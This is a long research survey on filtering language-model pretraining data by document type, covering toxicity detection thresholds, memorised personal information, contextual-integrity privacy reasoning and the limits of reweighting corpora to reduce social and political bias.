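Filters flag text that people would keep, and they also miss harmful text. Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters, and their annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. That figure doesn't apply to a whole crawl, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. Among 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed, a language model trained to judge safety flagged 2,948 for toxicity or harmful portrayals of people.

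### Toxicity rates by source

No published study seems to give toxicity rates for the CORE registers or the WebOrganizer formats. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers check samples of HPLT 3.0, which has register labels. They found pornography in fewer than 2% of documents in most languages, but reported the results by language, not by register.

In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) used classifiers to label more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots for toxicity, quality, subject and "type of speech", their term for document type. Adult content and online communities had the highest proportions of toxic pages. Pages on sensitive subjects, such as war and protests, also scored high for toxicity, but they had the third-highest proportion of high-quality pages of any subject. Most of these sensitive-subject pages were news articles, so a filter that removed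 them would delete well-written reports about unpleasant events.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured the percentage of toxic documents in several whole collections, using a classifier and, separately, a taxonomy of offensive terms.

| Collection | Main content | Classifier | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages linked from Reddit | 16.5% | 13.8% |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 10.5% | 16.6% |
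| OSCAR | Filtered Common Crawl | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| The Pile | Web pages, books, papers and code | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| C4 | Filtered Common Crawl | 5.8% | 0.01% |
| The Stack | Computer code | 1.2% | 1.9% |

According to the classifier, academic papers are toxic almost twice as often as C4's web pages, which is hard to believe. Papers are long, so they are more likely to contain a flagged phrase, and medical papers often name body parts. C4 has almost no offensive terms because its makers deleted every page with a word on their blocklist, yet the classifier still flagged 5.8% of the remaining pages.

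Toxicity rates from different studies can't be combined into a ranking of document types, because they depend on the detector as much as on the source. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that only 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText had a Perspective score of 0.5 or higher, about an eighth of the rate in the table. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate that 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech.

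Longpre and colleagues compared the parts of the Pile and found that books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content but also scored high for quality, so a developer who dropped the most toxic part of that corpus would lose its novels.

### Dropping all the forums

An invented example shows the effect of removing a document type when toxicity rates differ between types. Suppose 10% of a corpus of 100,000 documents are forum threads, and 6% of those are toxic. Another 20% are blog posts, with 2% toxic, and the remaining 70% are other types, with 1% toxic. The corpus then contains 600 toxic threads, 400 toxic blog posts and 700 other toxic documents, or 1,700 in total.

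Dropping the forums removes about 35% of the toxic documents. It also removes 9,400 harmless threads, which make up 94% of the discarded documents. The rate of toxic documents falls from 1.7% to about 1.2% (1,100 of 90,000). If the developer drops the blogs as well, the corpus shrinks by 30% and the rate is still 1%.

Changing the mixture can't lower the overall rate of toxic text below that of the cleanest document type, because the overall rate is an average of the rates for each type, weighted by their shares. Halving the share of forum threads, a milder option, would lower the rate only to about 1.5%.

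The 9,400 harmless threads may be hard to replace. Parmar and colleagues found that conversational text, which a chatbot's developer may want, is scarce on the web, while website homepages, news articles and blogs make up more than 65% of documents.

### A stricter threshold in some types

Instead of deleting forums, a developer can run a toxicity detector on every document and make it stricter for forums. The reason is that the same score is stronger evidence of toxicity in a type where toxicity is common. If r_t is the toxicity rate of type t and s is the detector's score, the odds that a document is toxic are

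odds = [r_t / (1 − r_t)] × [p(s | toxic) / p(s | harmless)].

Suppose a score is 20 times as common among toxic documents as among harmless ones. With the rates in the example, a forum thread with that score has a 56% chance of being toxic, compared with 29% for a blog post and 17% for the other documents. Deleting the thread and keeping the rest could be reasonable.

We can estimate the saving with a second set of invented numbers. At its lenient setting, the detector finds 60% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At its strict setting, it finds 85% and wrongly flags 5%.

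| Policy | Toxic documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Toxic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all forums | 600 | 9,400 | 1.22% |
| Lenient everywhere | 1,020 | 983 | 0.69% |
| Strict for forums, lenient elsewhere | 1,170 | 1,359 | 0.54% |
| Strict everywhere | 1,445 | 4,915 | 0.27% |

Even the lenient detector removes far more toxic text than dropping the forums does, and only about a tenth as much harmless text. Making the detector stricter for forums removes 2.5 harmless documents for each additional toxic one, compared with about 13 for making it stricter everywhere else. In this example, using the label to set thresholds works better than a single threshold, but most of the benefit comes from the detector.

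The calculation assumes the detector is equally accurate on every document type, which is doubtful for text unlike the comments it was trained on. A developer may therefore want a more lenient threshold for news, court reports and fiction, where many flagged passages quote or describe abuse. Reading a sample of flagged documents from each type would show where the false alarms are.

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of open models from Switzerland trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers used a toxicity classifier to drop the most toxic 5% of documents in each language, so the threshold varied by language rather than by document type. They still warn that the models may generate toxic text.

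Removing a fixed percentage of documents from each language makes sense if a classifier's scores are higher in some languages than in others. It would work badly for document types, whose true rates of toxicity probably differ. In the invented corpus, removing the top 5% of each type would discard 3,500 documents from the "everything else" group, which has only 700 toxic ones. It would remove 500 forum threads, leaving 100 toxic ones even if the detector were perfect.

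Direct filters also have drawbacks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* tested the filtering strategies from its survey and found that they reduced harmful content but also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Some filters also remove text in minority dialects. A stricter threshold for forums would make these losses worse if the affected groups do much of their writing there.

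### Removing documents compared with removing sources

Longpre and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same corpus, though their models are small by current standards. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the training text each time. For some models, they removed documents above a chosen Perspective score. For others, they removed one part of the Pile, such as books or Wikipedia.

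The researchers then had each model continue both harmless and offensive prompts and scored the toxicity of the continuations with Perspective. To measure how well each model detected toxicity, they trained it further on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive stereotypes, then tested it on new examples. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Text removed from the Pile | Share of corpus removed | Toxic output | Toxicity detection |
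|---|---|---|---|
| Documents scoring above 0.9 | 2.6% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| Documents scoring above 0.7 | 9.2% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 | 39.9% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% |
| Social text | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% |

Removing the 2.6% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxic output more than removing every book, and harmed detection slightly less. Removing all of Common Crawl, more than a quarter of the corpus, made little difference to toxic output. Removing Wikipedia increased toxic output, presumably because other text took its place.

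Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the output, which somewhat favours the direct filter in this comparison. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a few percent could be chance. The sources aren't document types in the usual sense. "Social text" consists of technical chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, Enron's emails, subtitles and posts from a technology news site, so removing it doesn't test the effect of removing ordinary forum threads.

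The trade-off between reducing toxic output and detecting toxicity was clearer on a version of C4 without the usual blocklist. Removing everything that scored above 0.3 for toxicity took out 39% of the text. The chance of getting at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts at a harmless prompt fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. Toxicity detection fell by 5.2%, mostly on examples designed to fool detectors, and the average question-answering score fell by 2.7%. The question-answering loss may come partly from having less text.

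When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, toxicity detection improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%. A company building a moderation tool might accept that tradeoff. They recommend that developers prioritize detection during pretraining, because later training and steering can reduce toxic output.

The blocklist was a less efficient filter than Perspective. The blocklist removed 21% of C4 and reduced toxic output by 25.6%, while a filter that dropped documents scoring above 0.7 on Perspective's scale removed only 14% and reduced toxic output by 23.8%. A quality filter that preferred text resembling Wikipedia and books raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, though it improved most other scores.

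### Keeping toxic text and suppressing it later

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested the idea that later steps can make up for toxic training text. It trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. 4chan is a single forum, so the experiment also tested including or excluding a very toxic example of one document type.

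The researchers then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. In each cell, the first number is for the model trained without 4chan data and the second is for the model trained with 10% 4chan data.

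| Treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan was the more toxic of the two before any treatment to reduce toxicity, but the less toxic after every treatment. The proposed explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other ideas, so that suppressing it does less damage elsewhere. In support of this, simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan than from that of a model trained without it.

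Stronger steering also damaged the 4chan model more, so comparing the rows overstates its advantage. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one led to about the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because toxicity fell sharply on both sets of prompts with almost no difference in loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples helped much less, lowering the ToxiGen score from 39.3 to 37.6.

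Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it helped less when the researchers added more. Developers may not need to add 4chan to their own data, however. The comparison model had trained only on C4, whose makers had already removed pages with offensive words, and an ordinary crawl may contain enough toxic text to have the same effect. The result still weakens the case for dropping forums to make a chatbot less toxic, since almost every chatbot goes through further training.

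### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. If a 1,000-word forum thread contains one 30-word insult, deleting the thread loses 970 harmless words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing documents with removing individual tokens. They filtered medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology.

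A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to decide whether the token was medical. In one version of the method, the model could read medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced them with a placeholder. The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the resulting data.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. When the token filter used placeholders, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the largest token-filtered model's performance on medical text. For document filtering, it needed about 1/30.

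These results may not carry over to toxicity. Most medical knowledge depends on specialised words, so filtering out those words removes much of the knowledge. But people can be cruel in ordinary words, which a model will learn from harmless text regardless of the filter.

Rathi and Radford use this difference to explain why, after further training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary ones. It only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Recognising toxicity is harder, because the words are familiar and only their use is toxic. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that they make poor distinctions within the area the filter removed. A model that had seen no abuse might similarly struggle to tell an insult from a quotation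 of one.

There is some evidence that working at a finer level helps with toxicity too. When Korbak and colleagues tagged toxic text instead of deleting it, tagging sentences worked better than tagging whole documents. But no one seems to have compared token filtering with document filtering for toxic text, or compared either with removing a register or format. Type-specific thresholds are also untested. A fair experiment would remove the same amount of text by each method, give every model the same later training, and grade the output with a classifier not used for filtering.

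Parmar and colleagues had the labels for such a comparison but measured only general accuracy. They grouped the text in five Common Crawl snapshots by one label at a time and used the groups to set the sampling shares. Grouping by document type across the whole corpus raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 57.3%, while grouping by toxicity lowered it to 55.0%. The sampling method they recommend for English spreads weight evenly across groups, which would have increased the toxic pages' share if they used it here, so the drop doesn't show that removing toxic text is harmful.

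## Filtering personal information by document type

A page's document type gives some idea of whom its author expected to read it, and a search for phone numbers can't show that, so the case for type labels is stronger for privacy than for toxicity. In one collection of scanned paper documents, a single type contained about two thirds of the pages with sensitive details. But no study seems to report such rates for the registers or formats of web pages. The developers of Olmo 3 used document type to filter personal information from PDFs, but not from web pages.

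### How models repeat personal details

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them word for word. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured this with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They confirmed by hand that 483 strings in the Pile were real email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses (numbers that identify a device on the internet). They then gave each model up to 80 tokens from the text before a string and let it continue with its most probable tokens.

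The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 66 of the 483 strings exactly: 42 of 214 email addresses and 18 of 127 IP addresses, but only 6 of 142 phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 13 strings. Most of the increase came below 2.8 billion parameters, and the rates for email and IP addresses didn't change above that size.

These prompts favour the model, because someone who already has the preceding text may well have the address too. With prompts of only ten tokens, the largest model's output had an average similarity of 0.34 to the real string. The score is

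similarity = 1 − d / n,

where n is the length of the real string and d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into it. This doesn't mean that a third of the strings leaked. A model that merely guesses the ending "@gmail.com" of a 20-character address already scores about 0.5.

Subramani and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 that linked memorisation to a model's size and to how often a passage occurs in the training data. Deduplication therefore protects privacy as well as saving compute, but it works poorly on short strings. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated passages within web pages only if they were at least 500 bytes long, so an email address at the bottom of a thousand otherwise different pages would remain in the data.

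### Identifiers and disclosures

Email addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers have standard forms, so a developer can search for them with a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. Regular expressions can't reliably match a disclosure such as "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March", which has no standard form and may matter far more to the writer than a phone number.

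Even identifiers are hard to detect accurately. Subramani and colleagues detected 1.28 million apparent US phone numbers in the Pile but estimate that only 278,000 were real. One false match was 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas area code but is the largest value of a common integer type in programming. The researchers suggest that choosing detectors for each part of the Pile could greatly reduce such errors. Document-type labels would let a developer do the same with a web crawl, for example by turning off the phone detector on pages of code.

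Detectors based on language models can use more context. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a compact detector that covers 12 kinds of structured identifier and outperforms larger models. Its developers set its thresholds on chatbot conversations and warn that other text may need new ones. Detectors have also been hard to compare, so *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten datasets into a benchmark covering 48 kinds of personal information.

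Commercial tools vary in how reliably they detect even the most sensitive identifiers. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested four detectors on 1,773 scanned pages. The best found 97% of the pages with a US Social Security number, and the worst found 70%. Seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive detail the study looked for were covered by none of the detectors, and none could tell a home address from an employer's.

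The best evidence on disclosures comes from Japan, where the law specially protects eleven kinds of personal information, including medical history, disability and criminal record, even after it is published online. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, searched 2.61 million Japanese web texts for such information. They kept the 1.06 million that named a person, had two small language models check them, and passed the 2,373 that both models flagged to a larger model. After some manual corrections, 1,216 texts remained, or about one in 2,100 of the original texts.

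The true number is probably several times higher. One of the small models flagged 72,262 texts by itself, and 11 of the 100 that the researchers checked were real cases. That suggests about 8,000 real cases, although with a sample of 100 the number could plausibly be anywhere from 4,000 to 14,000. The search also skipped every text that didn't contain a name.

Minamoto and colleagues then trained faster classifiers on the texts they had found. The best scored above 95% in cross-validation, but when they ran it on the rest of the named texts, fewer than half of the ones it flagged disclosed anything about an identifiable person. Most of the others only discussed illness, disability or crime. The task is difficult because a name and a diagnosis can be far apart on a page, and a classifier has to detect whether the diagnosis is that person's. A model with about 120 billion parameters was right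 about 70% of the time, but the researchers considered it too expensive to run on a whole corpus. Even their best small classifier would need more than a month on eight GPUs to process 184 million texts.

### Privacy as a matter of setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why document type might help. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information is passed on in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it, rather than on the information alone. Whether it fits depends on who passes the information on, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, that breaks the terms on which the patient shared it.

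Training a model on a web page moves the page's text into a new setting, where anyone can ask about it. A crawl doesn't record how the writer expected the information to be shared, but the document type gives some indication. A forum member writes for other members, while a company writes a product page for any possible customer. The type therefore suggests the likely audience and the kind of information involved. It is a weaker guide to the terms on which the information was shared, such as a promise of confidentiality.

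While filtering academic PDFs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also found that detecting personal information worked only if they took the document's type into account. They used the test "is this document type intended for public dissemination?"

Five kinds of page show how far this reasoning goes.

| Page | Personal details it might contain | Likely audience | Effect of masking email addresses and phone numbers |
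|---|---|---|---|
| Company contact page | Names and work numbers of staff | Anyone who wants to reach the company | Removes much of the useful content |
| Personal blog | The writer's illness, a sister's divorce | Friends and regular readers | Leaves both |
| Support forum | Symptoms and medication, under a nickname | People with the same condition | Leaves both |
| Court record | A defendant's name, address and charge | Anyone checking the work of the courts | Leaves all three |
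| News report | Names of officials, suspects and victims | The general public | Leaves the names |

A company's contact page is the easiest case, because the company published the phone numbers for strangers to use. The developer could use the page's document-type label to decide to keep them, even if a detector can't distinguish work numbers from home numbers.

Support forums are the strongest case for stricter treatment. Members share details that they might hide from an employer, and because they often use nicknames, a search that starts with people's names would miss their posts. But the CORE scheme has a single label for all interactive discussion, so a thread about epilepsy gets the same label as one about a broken boiler. A developer would also need a topic label, which WebOrganizer provides.

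The blog's writer chose to mention the illness, but the sister may not have agreed to anything, and the same label covers both disclosures. The theory supports conflicting conclusions about court records. Courts publish them so that the public can check how judges use their power, and a developer applying Ettinger and colleagues' test would probably keep them. But someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour's twenty-year-old conviction isn't checking a judge's work, and Japanese law protects that information wherever it appears.

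A news report can name both a minister and the victim of a burglary. Removing every name would deprive a model of information about public life, so whether to remove a name has to depend on the person rather than the type of page. Idahl and colleagues take this approach in propella-1, whose instructions distinguish mentions of public figures and academic authors from genuine privacy concerns.

### Measured rates of personal information

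Audits of web text mostly report results by collection. *What's In My Big Data?* searched several collections for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and found many of them in the English part of mC4, a multilingual web corpus, even for its size. The audit covers only identifiers with a standard form, which the paper describes as a small proportion of the personal information present.

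Larson and Leach report how often sensitive details appear in each document type, though in scanned pages rather than web text. They studied RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, divided equally into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and résumés. Annotators read every page and found sensitive details on 15,956 of them, or 4.0%. They ignored names and business addresses, since these appear on almost every letterhead.

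Résumés contained personal information much more often than the average page. In a sample of them, 43.6% gave a date of birth, 19.9% a place of birth and 7.7% a Social Security number. If 43.6% of all 25,000 résumés give a date of birth, résumés make up about 10,900 of the 15,956 affected pages. Removing them would then shrink the collection by one sixteenth but eliminate at least two thirds of the affected pages, and about 1.3% or less of the remaining pages would be affected. Whether a page is a résumé would explain at least 27% of the variation in whether pages are affected, compared with about 5% for forum threads in the earlier invented example, where every toxic document was a forum thread.

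These rates can't be applied to the web. The pages date from roughly the 1950s to 2006, and for much of that period employers used Social Security numbers to identify staff. The résumés also became public in an unusual way, through lawsuits years after employees gave them to an employer. Someone who posts a résumé on a personal website today wants strangers to read it. A classifier would give both résumés the same label, although only the first left the setting its author wrote it for. The label describes how people usually share résumés, not how a particular copy reached the web.

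Researchers could already calculate how often personal information is detected in each web register. Oepen and colleagues released HPLT 3.0 with register labels and a list of the identifiers that a multilingual detector found in each document. Idahl and colleagues have since added a yes-or-no label for personal information to about 695 million of the dataset's German and Finnish documents. Nobody seems to have published a table that combines these labels. Such a table would show only where the detectors find personal information, so people would need to check a sample from each register.

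### What developers do now

The usual practice is to search for identifiers and replace them. For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers, but not phone numbers. They skipped code and mathematical text, where false matches are common, so they already used a rough kind of document type to decide where to run a detector.

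*Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus whose makers replaced the personal identifiers on pages with five or fewer (0.02% of Common Crawl documents) and deleted pages with six or more (another 0.001%). They reasoned that a page full of phone numbers probably exposes other details too. That reasoning fits a leaked customer list, but the rule also deletes a university's staff directory, which a document-type label could help to save. The rule also leaves a blogger's account of a breakdown untouched.

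Oepen and colleagues deleted documents in which a scanner found leaked credentials such as passwords. They annotated other identifiers but left them in the text, expecting whoever trains a model to mask them or drop the document. Idahl and colleagues also leave the decision to the user, who can use their labels to select pages by both content type and the presence of personal information. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the labels to find private details.

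The filter for Olmo 3's PDFs follows the argument from contextual integrity most closely. One language model checked the first page of each document for sensitive identifiers, such as a government ID, and for medical, employment or similar details linked to a named person. A second, smaller model identified the document's type from the first 5,000 characters. Ettinger and colleagues then wrote rules that used both results to decide which documents to remove. The filter removed nearly 8 million PDFs, or 4.9% of the total. It could miss private details that appear only on later pages.

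### Masking, dropping and opting out

| Method | What it removes | What it misses | Other text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking identifiers | Email addresses and numbers in a standard form | Illnesses, convictions and most other disclosures | A few characters per match |
| Dropping a document type | Every personal detail on pages with that label | The same kinds of detail on other pages | All the harmless pages of that type |
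| Honouring opt-outs | Pages that site owners have closed to crawlers | People whose details appear on someone else's site | Whole sites or sections |
| Judging type and content together | Private documents such as bank statements | Details outside the part that the model reads | Public documents that the model misjudges |

Masking removes so little text that there is little reason not to do it. Larson and Leach instead replaced real details with invented ones of the same kind, which also makes any detail they missed harder to recognise as real. This changed none of a document classifier's predictions on 445 résumés. But they had marked the position of each detail by hand, which is impossible for a web crawl.

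Dropping personal blogs, comment sections and question-and-answer forums would remove many disclosures that masking can't, though disclosures in news reports and court records would remain. These three formats make up about 32% of the text in Wettig and colleagues' corpus. The Japanese search suggests that protected disclosures appear in well under 1% of web texts, so most of the deleted text would be harmless, as when filtering forums for toxicity. The model would also lose first-person accounts of losing a job or living with an illness, and would have to learn about these experiences mostly from leaflets and articles. Some groups of writers would have more of their text removed than others.

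Opt-outs depend on a file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should skip. Oepen and colleagues applied these files to their older crawls from the Internet Archive, obeying every version of a site's file captured during each crawl. Those crawls ended in 2020, so a ban added in 2023 had no effect on them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead applied the January 2025 versions of the files to text going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. An earlier experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that losing this much text hardly changes average benchmark scores.

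A site's owner makes this choice, and the people it affects often have no say. A forum member can't edit the forum's robots.txt file, nor can a burglary victim named in a newspaper edit the newspaper's. The method also works poorly for small sites. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the million English sites and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text, and kept pages from any site whose file they couldn't retrieve. A blogger with a small personal site may have asked crawlers to stay away without the developers ever checking the file.

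Developers can also make it harder for a model to repeat its training text. Apertus uses a variant of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that the model doesn't learn to predict every word of a passage. This largely prevented the model from reciting passages from books, even passages it had seen 128 times. But the loss left out only about 2% of tokens (0.3 trillion of 15 trillion). If the omitted tokens were spread evenly, a five-token phone number would have a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of remaining complete. The loss also might not stop a model from learning that a named person has an illness and stating it in other words.

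Document type may be most useful for deciding where to look for disclosures of personal information. Minamoto and colleagues propose using a fast classifier to find texts about illness, disability or crime, then a stronger model to check whether each one exposes an identifiable person. A developer could add type labels to the first step and send health forums and personal blogs to the stronger model more readily than encyclopedia articles, without deleting any type. Nobody seems to have tested whether this finds more disclosures for the same amount of computing.

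## How far balancing document types can reduce bias

Changing the mix of document types affects a bias only if the bias differs between types. Even then, a group's share of the corpus can't exceed its share of the type where it is best represented. Researchers have found substantial biases within single types, such as school newspapers and political news. Crawlers and filters also leave out some people's writing before anyone sets the mix. No published experiment seems to have rebalanced document types and then measured a model's social or political bias.

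### Three kinds of bias

A corpus can be biased in whose writing it includes. For example, it may contain little text by people in rural areas or by speakers of a minority dialect. It can also be biased in how it portrays a group, regardless of who wrote the text. And it can lean politically by containing more of one side's opinions than the other's.

Correcting one of these biases can leave the others unchanged. Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016), in *Shirtless and Dangerous*, searched 1.8 billion words of stories from Wattpad, an online community for fiction writers. Dominant men and submissive women were common in nearly every genre, and women were as likely as men to write such stereotypes. Adding stories by women would therefore improve the balance of authors without changing how the stories portray women.

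### The limit on reweighting

Suppose a proportion p_r of the documents of type r have some trait, such as being in a particular dialect, and the developer gives type r a share w_r of the corpus. The trait's overall share is

P = Σ w_r p_r, where Σ w_r = 1.

Like the overall rate of toxic text, this is a weighted average of the rates in each type, so it must lie between the lowest rate, p_min, and the highest, p_max:

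p_min ≤ P ≤ p_max.

In a hypothetical corpus of forum threads, blogs and news, a dialect accounts for 4% of the threads, 1% of the blogs and 0.2% of the news.

| Mixture | Forums | Blogs | News | Dialect's share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.82% |
| Forums doubled | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.20% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.73% |
| Mostly forums, no news | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 3.00% |
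| Forums only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.00% |

If 10% of the model's users speak the dialect, no mixture of document types can match that share in the corpus. Even reaching 3% would require dropping the news and filling two thirds of the corpus with forum threads, which were among the less useful registers in the Turku group's benchmark tests.

A developer who can recognise the dialect could do better by sampling dialect documents within each type at five times the rate of other documents. That would raise the dialect's share to about 3.8% and keep the original proportions of forums, blogs and news. If the corpus has no extra dialect text, each dialect document would appear about five times, which is slightly more repetition than earlier studies found harmless.

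The limit applies when documents are sampled at random within each type. *SampleMix* (2025) describes such sampling as the standard procedure for mixing domains and proposes choosing documents individually instead. Selecting documents within a type changes p_r itself, so it can raise or lower the limit.

The same limit applies to portrayal, if p_r is the proportion of passages about a group that are negative and w_r is the type's share of all passages about the group. But a comparison between two groups can behave differently. Suppose 60% of news passages about either group are positive, as are 80% of travel passages. Group A appears in 800 news passages and 200 travel passages, and group B in 200 news passages and 800 travel passages. Overall, 64% of the passages about A are positive, compared with 76% for B, although neither type treats the groups differently.

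In that case the bias comes entirely from the mix of document types, and removing the news would eliminate it. Halving the news would shrink the gap only from 12 points to 11.

These calculations describe the text, and a model trained on it may exaggerate or weaken a bias. A developer can still use them to quickly rule out reweighting, because no mixture of document types will make the trait common if it is rare in every type.

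### Biases within a type

School newspapers are a good test of how much bias remains when the type of publication stays the same. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and scored them with their copy of GPT-3's quality filter, which was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how much each of several local factors changed the average score when the others stayed the same.

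| Difference between schools | Change in average score, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Area entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| Every adult has a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Median home value doubles | +1.0 |
| Number of students doubles | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The estimates imply a gap of about 12 points (6.9 + 0.4 × 5.9 + 3 × 1.0) between a school in an urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 and one in a rural area where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The researchers also didn't train a model to test whether the gap affects its behaviour.

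Part of the gap may come from what students write about. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and sport articles scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter's scores therefore varied widely even within a fairly narrow document type.

Giving news a fixed share of the corpus wouldn't remove this bias if the developer then used such a filter to choose the news pages. The filter would usually choose articles from urban schools and professional newspapers over articles from rural schools.

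Portrayals also vary within news. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model trained on C4 to choose between two ethnicities in 294,000 questions, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model's answers were most favourable to, and "Arab" was among those they were least favourable to. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points narrowed to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles.

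Dodge and colleagues didn't establish that this text caused the model's preference. They suggest that choosing websites carefully might reduce such a bias, but they doubt that it could control many biases at once. A site may cover one pair of groups evenly and another quite unevenly. Document types offer less precise control than websites, because a single type combines thousands of sites.

### Political leaning in news and on Reddit

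In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) varied political leaning and document type separately. They built six collections of similar size, three from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful content, then further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection. They measured the effect with the political compass test, which converts reactions to 62 statements into a social score and an economic score. Both run from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

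Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The most striking change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other changes were small.

| Further training text | Average change in RoBERTa's social score | Average change in its economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

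Reddit text had more effect on the social score, while news had more effect on the economic score. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because news often covers the economy, while political discussion on social media tends to be about social controversies. Document type seems to have affected which views changed most, and the politics of the text affected the direction of the change. A developer who halved the share of forum threads would probably weaken their influence, but couldn't tell from the document-type labels whether the model would move left or right.

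If one document type leans clearly to one political side, we may be able to guess which way cutting it would shift a model. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 43% of Reddit's users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, so cutting Reddit text might move a model to the right. Other forums would get the same label as Reddit, but cutting their text wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

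Training on partisan text also had small effects on practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9, compared with 85.1 for its left-leaning counterpart.

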